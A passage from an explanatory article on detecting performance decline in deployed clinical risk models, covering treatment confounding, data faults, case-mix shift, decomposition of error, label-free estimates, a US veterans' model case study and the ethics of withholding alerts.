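- Share of untreated patients who deteriorate: 14 / 50 = 28%

The true figure is 40%. Reweighting recovers it by having each untreated patient also represent similar patients whom staff treated. The ten untreated severe patients represent 50, so each counts five times, and each untreated moderate patient counts 1.25 times. That gives 6 × 5 + 8 × 1.25 = 40 deteriorations among 100 patients.

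Reweighting fails if staff treat every severe patient, because no untreated severe patients remain to represent the treated ones. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that this becomes more likely as the model becomes more accurate. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) point out that some hospitals also treat everyone above a fixed score, which rules out reweighting altogether. Reweighting can also mislead if staff choose whom to treat for reasons not in the record, such as how ill somebody looks.

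Another approach is to have the model predict two risks for each patient, one with treatment and one without, and to compare the outcome with the prediction for the care the patient received. If the model predicts a 40% risk of deterioration without treatment and 20% with it, and 20 of 100 treated patients deteriorate, the alarm does not sound because the outcomes match the prediction.

Feng and colleagues tested this approach in a simulation of a model that predicts hospital readmissions. Clinicians could respond to a high predicted risk by booking a follow-up appointment, and partway through each run the true risk rose for some or all patients. Among the methods that accounted for treatment, comparing predicted risks with outcomes detected the change most reliably. Monitoring the raw share of correct predictions was the fastest method when the risk rose for everyone, partly because follow-up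 had already lowered the share of correct flags, but it was among the slowest in other cases. Assigning follow-up at random sped up detection only in some conditions and made little difference to the best method.

The weak point of this comparison is the predicted effect of treatment. If staff treat every flagged patient, 20 deteriorations also fit the last column of the earlier table, where the model has become worse and the treatment has no effect. The comparison would then miss a real loss. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) acknowledges a similar circularity. Its main tests assumed that its estimates of treatment effects were correct, and its data did not support the assumptions needed for reweighting.

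A randomised trial avoids the problem because chance decides who receives the treatment, so evaluators can use the untreated group to measure how well the model predicts. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens developed a way to use the treated group as well, which makes the estimate more precise. Simply averaging the results from both groups can select the wrong model. Treated patients who benefit do not deteriorate, so the average favours a model that gives high scores to patients whom the treatment does not help.

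### Four causes of an apparent decline

The table gives four reasons besides treatment why a model may appear to get worse, with a check for each. Creatinine is a substance in the blood that shows how well the kidneys work.

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Broken data feed or changed unit | The laboratory switches creatinine from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, so the numbers rise 88-fold | Compare missing values, the age of the data and the usual range with last month's, and recalculate some inputs from the original records |
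| Different patient mix | A nearby hospital closes and more elderly patients arrive | Compare ages, diagnoses and routes of admission, and calculate accuracy separately for each group |
| Changed relation between inputs and outcomes | A new infection makes patients with the same readings more likely to deteriorate | Compare outcomes for similar patients who received similar care before and after |
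| Changed recording of outcomes | The hospital starts to count transfers to a new observation unit as deteriorations | Ask clinicians to apply one definition to a random sample of old and new records |

The data feed should be checked first, because a fault there can look like the next two causes. If the model receives missing test results as normal values, the ward's patients seem healthier, and those with "normal" results seem to deteriorate more often than before.

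Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured what happens when an operator assumes the wrong cause. Their model predicted which customers would leave a music streaming service. In one scenario, customers listened less. In another, a fault recorded zero listening for half of them. The researchers then used two existing methods to estimate the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's flags that are correct with the share of departing customers it flags. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

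| What had changed | Assuming no change | Assuming different customers | Assuming a data fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was right. When both things had changed, assuming no change worked better than either method.

Leest and colleagues propose reproducing each known fault in old data whose outcomes have arrived. If 30% of creatinine results are now missing, the operator deletes results from last year's records until 30% are missing there too, runs the model again and sees how much accuracy falls. Weighting the old patients to resemble the current ones accounts for a change in the patient mix. This shows which repair is worth making first, since a short delay may do more harm than a large gap in the data. Separating the effects of data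 faults from those of the changed patient mix generally improved the estimates. But the faults were simulated, and in the main tests the method did not have to detect which ones were present.

### Dividing a drop between inputs and relation

Once outcomes have arrived, an operator can calculate how much of a decline comes from different patients and how much from a changed relation. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this by comparing both periods on the kinds of patient that they have in common. Let *L*(relation, mix) be the model's average error for a given relation between inputs and outcomes and a given mix of patients:

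*L*(new, new) − *L*(old, old) = [*L*(old, shared) − *L*(old, old)] + [*L*(new, shared) − *L*(old, shared)] + [*L*(new, new) − *L*(new, shared)]

Only the mix changes in the first and third brackets, and only the relation changes in the middle one. If a type of patient makes up a share *p* of the old mix and *q* of the new one, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to *pq*/(*p* + *q*), so a type missing from either period gets no weight.

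Suppose a ward's patients change from 75% younger and 25% older to the reverse. The model's error rate rises from 10% to 12% for younger patients and from 20% to 26% for older ones. The shared mix is half younger and half older patients.

- Overall error: from 12.5% to 22.5%, a rise of 10 points
- First change of mix: 15 − 12.5 = 2.5 points
- Changed relation: 19 − 15 = 4 points
- Second change of mix: 22.5 − 19 = 3.5 points

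The different mix accounts for six of the ten points. With dozens of inputs, almost no two patients are alike, so Cai and colleagues train a second model to predict which period each patient comes from. They give the most weight to patients whose period the model cannot predict confidently.

They tested the method on a model that predicted from census data whether people had jobs. The model was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where it was trained, but for only 61% in Maryland. The changed relation between the data and employment accounted for 6.29 percentage points of the drop, and the two changes in the mix of people accounted for 0.78 and 1.35. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the states. When they added education and trained a new model on West Virginia data, it was right for 70% of people in Maryland.

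That case also shows a limit of the method. If the two states differ in an input that nobody recorded, such as education, the difference looks like a changed relation, even if people with the same education have the same chance of a job in both states. A broken feed also looks like a changed relation, and so does successful treatment. In the example of the 100 flagged patients, the prevented cases would have this effect, although the model predicts as well as before.

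The division fails when the two periods share no kinds of patient, as when an operator moves a model from adult wards to a children's hospital. It also works only for error measures that can be averaged over individual patients, which excludes the F1 score.

### Estimating accuracy before outcomes arrive

An operator who cannot wait for outcomes can estimate accuracy from the model's own predictions. If 100 flagged patients have an average predicted risk of 40%, about 40 of them should deteriorate. If the average falls to 35% next month, so does the estimated share of correct flags. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes two similar methods for models that sort cases into categories. One uses the drop in average confidence as its estimate of the drop in accuracy, and the other counts every prediction below a set confidence as wrong.

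These estimates assume that a predicted risk of 40% still means that 40 in 100 patients will deteriorate. That can remain true when the patient mix changes, but not when the relation between readings and risk changes. Suppose a new infection doubles the risk of 200 unflagged patients whose readings look the same as before. The model still gives each of them a 5% risk, so the estimate includes 10 deteriorations, but 20 occur. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a model may still report high confidence in predictions that have become wrong.

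A more elaborate method has the same limit. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains a second model to predict the first one's errors, but notes that the resulting alarm's reliability is hard to establish without outcomes. According to *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023), earlier research showed that no method can consistently estimate accuracy from unlabelled data without assuming what kind of change has occurred.

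### A risk model for US veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model called CAN to estimate each patient's risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied one fixed version of the model to records from 2016 to 2020 and followed outcomes into 2021. They used one score per patient per year, a total of 27.8 million scores for 7.2 million veterans, and counted the top 10% as high risk.

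| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients admitted or dead within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Share of correct flags | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Hit rate | about 48% | 48% |
| Average predicted risk | 3.7% | 3.7% |

Kolla and colleagues describe this as a decline in performance, equivalent to about 18,000 more false positives. But the model flags a fixed share of patients, so fewer outcomes automatically mean fewer correct flags:

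Share of correct flags = hit rate × outcome rate / share flagged

With a hit rate of 48% in both years, this gives 18.0% for 2016 and 14.3% for 2020. The fall in outcomes therefore explains nearly all of the drop. The model found about the same share of the patients who went on to have an outcome, and a standard measure of how well it ranked patients remained stable.

The average predicted risk was the same in both years, so it gave no warning. An estimate based on the predicted risks would have overstated admissions and deaths after the 2020 scores by roughly 40,000.

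It is less clear why there were fewer outcomes. Most of the change came with the COVID-19 pandemic, when some people who would normally have gone to hospital may have stayed at home. If so, the patients were as ill as before, but the outcome had become a poorer measure of illness. Counting deaths separately would help, because deaths are recorded even when people stay at home. The researchers also found that 19 inputs had shifted, and said such changes contributed to the decline. But retraining the model without those inputs did not reduce the decline, and they did not measure whether the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed.

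### Audits and withheld alerts

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that US and European regulators encourage hospitals to monitor their models but do not specify how to detect a decline in performance. The least intrusive option is an audit, in which clinicians review a random sample of recent cases. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that audits of clinical AI judges include outputs the judge rejected as well as those it accepted. For a model that flags patients, this means reviewing unflagged patients too. In the earlier example, 20 of the 900 unflagged patients deteriorated, so a random sample of 100 unflagged patients would include about two who deteriorated. An audit can find missing outcomes, wrong units and changed definitions, but it cannot show whether a treated patient would have deteriorated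 without treatment.

Randomly withholding some alerts can answer that question, but it can also harm patients. To estimate a 40% share of correct flags to within ten percentage points, a hospital would have to withhold alerts for about 92 flagged patients. If the alerts prevent 20 cases per 100 patients, about 18 of the 92 would deteriorate unnecessarily. Repeating the measurement every three months would raise that to about 74 a year. If the alerts prevent nothing, withholding them is harmless but also unnecessary, because the hospital can measure accuracy from the unaltered outcomes.

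Withholding alerts is therefore easiest to defend before anyone knows whether they help. Their benefit is often uncertain. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* notes that neither systematic reviews nor randomised trials have found a clear clinical benefit from early warning scores. A single fixed-length trial can then measure both the model's accuracy and the effect of the alerts. If the trial shows that alerts prevent half of the predicted cases, the hospital can turn them on for everyone and double the recorded share of correct flags to estimate what it would be without the alerts. This correction holds only while the treatment remains equally effective.

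Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, followed a similar plan with an alert about unnecessary repeat blood tests. *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* reports that they randomised the alert for three months, found that it worked and then gave it to everyone. Missing such an alert does a patient little harm, so the trial is a weak precedent for withholding warnings of cardiac arrest.

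Asking every patient for consent is often impractical. US rules allow researchers to proceed without consent if, among other conditions, the study poses no more than minimal risk. *Exception from Informed Consent and Waiver of Informed Consent* describes a continuing dispute over what counts as minimal. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a trial, on the general wards of four hospitals, of a model that predicts cardiac arrest. The trial received a waiver partly because the alerts only add to standard care. That argument weakens once there is good evidence that the alerts save lives. The trial has a stepped-wedge design, in which groups of patients start receiving the alerts at different, randomly chosen times, so no group goes without them permanently.

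A hospital can also test whether alerts help without withholding any, by comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) develops this approach for models that change over time. If the threshold is 30%, patients with predicted risks of 29% and 31% are nearly alike, but only those at 31% set off an alert. A sudden drop in deteriorations at the threshold would therefore suggest that the alerts help. The hospital can learn little from this comparison about patients with a predicted risk of 80%, because it has no similar patients without an alert.
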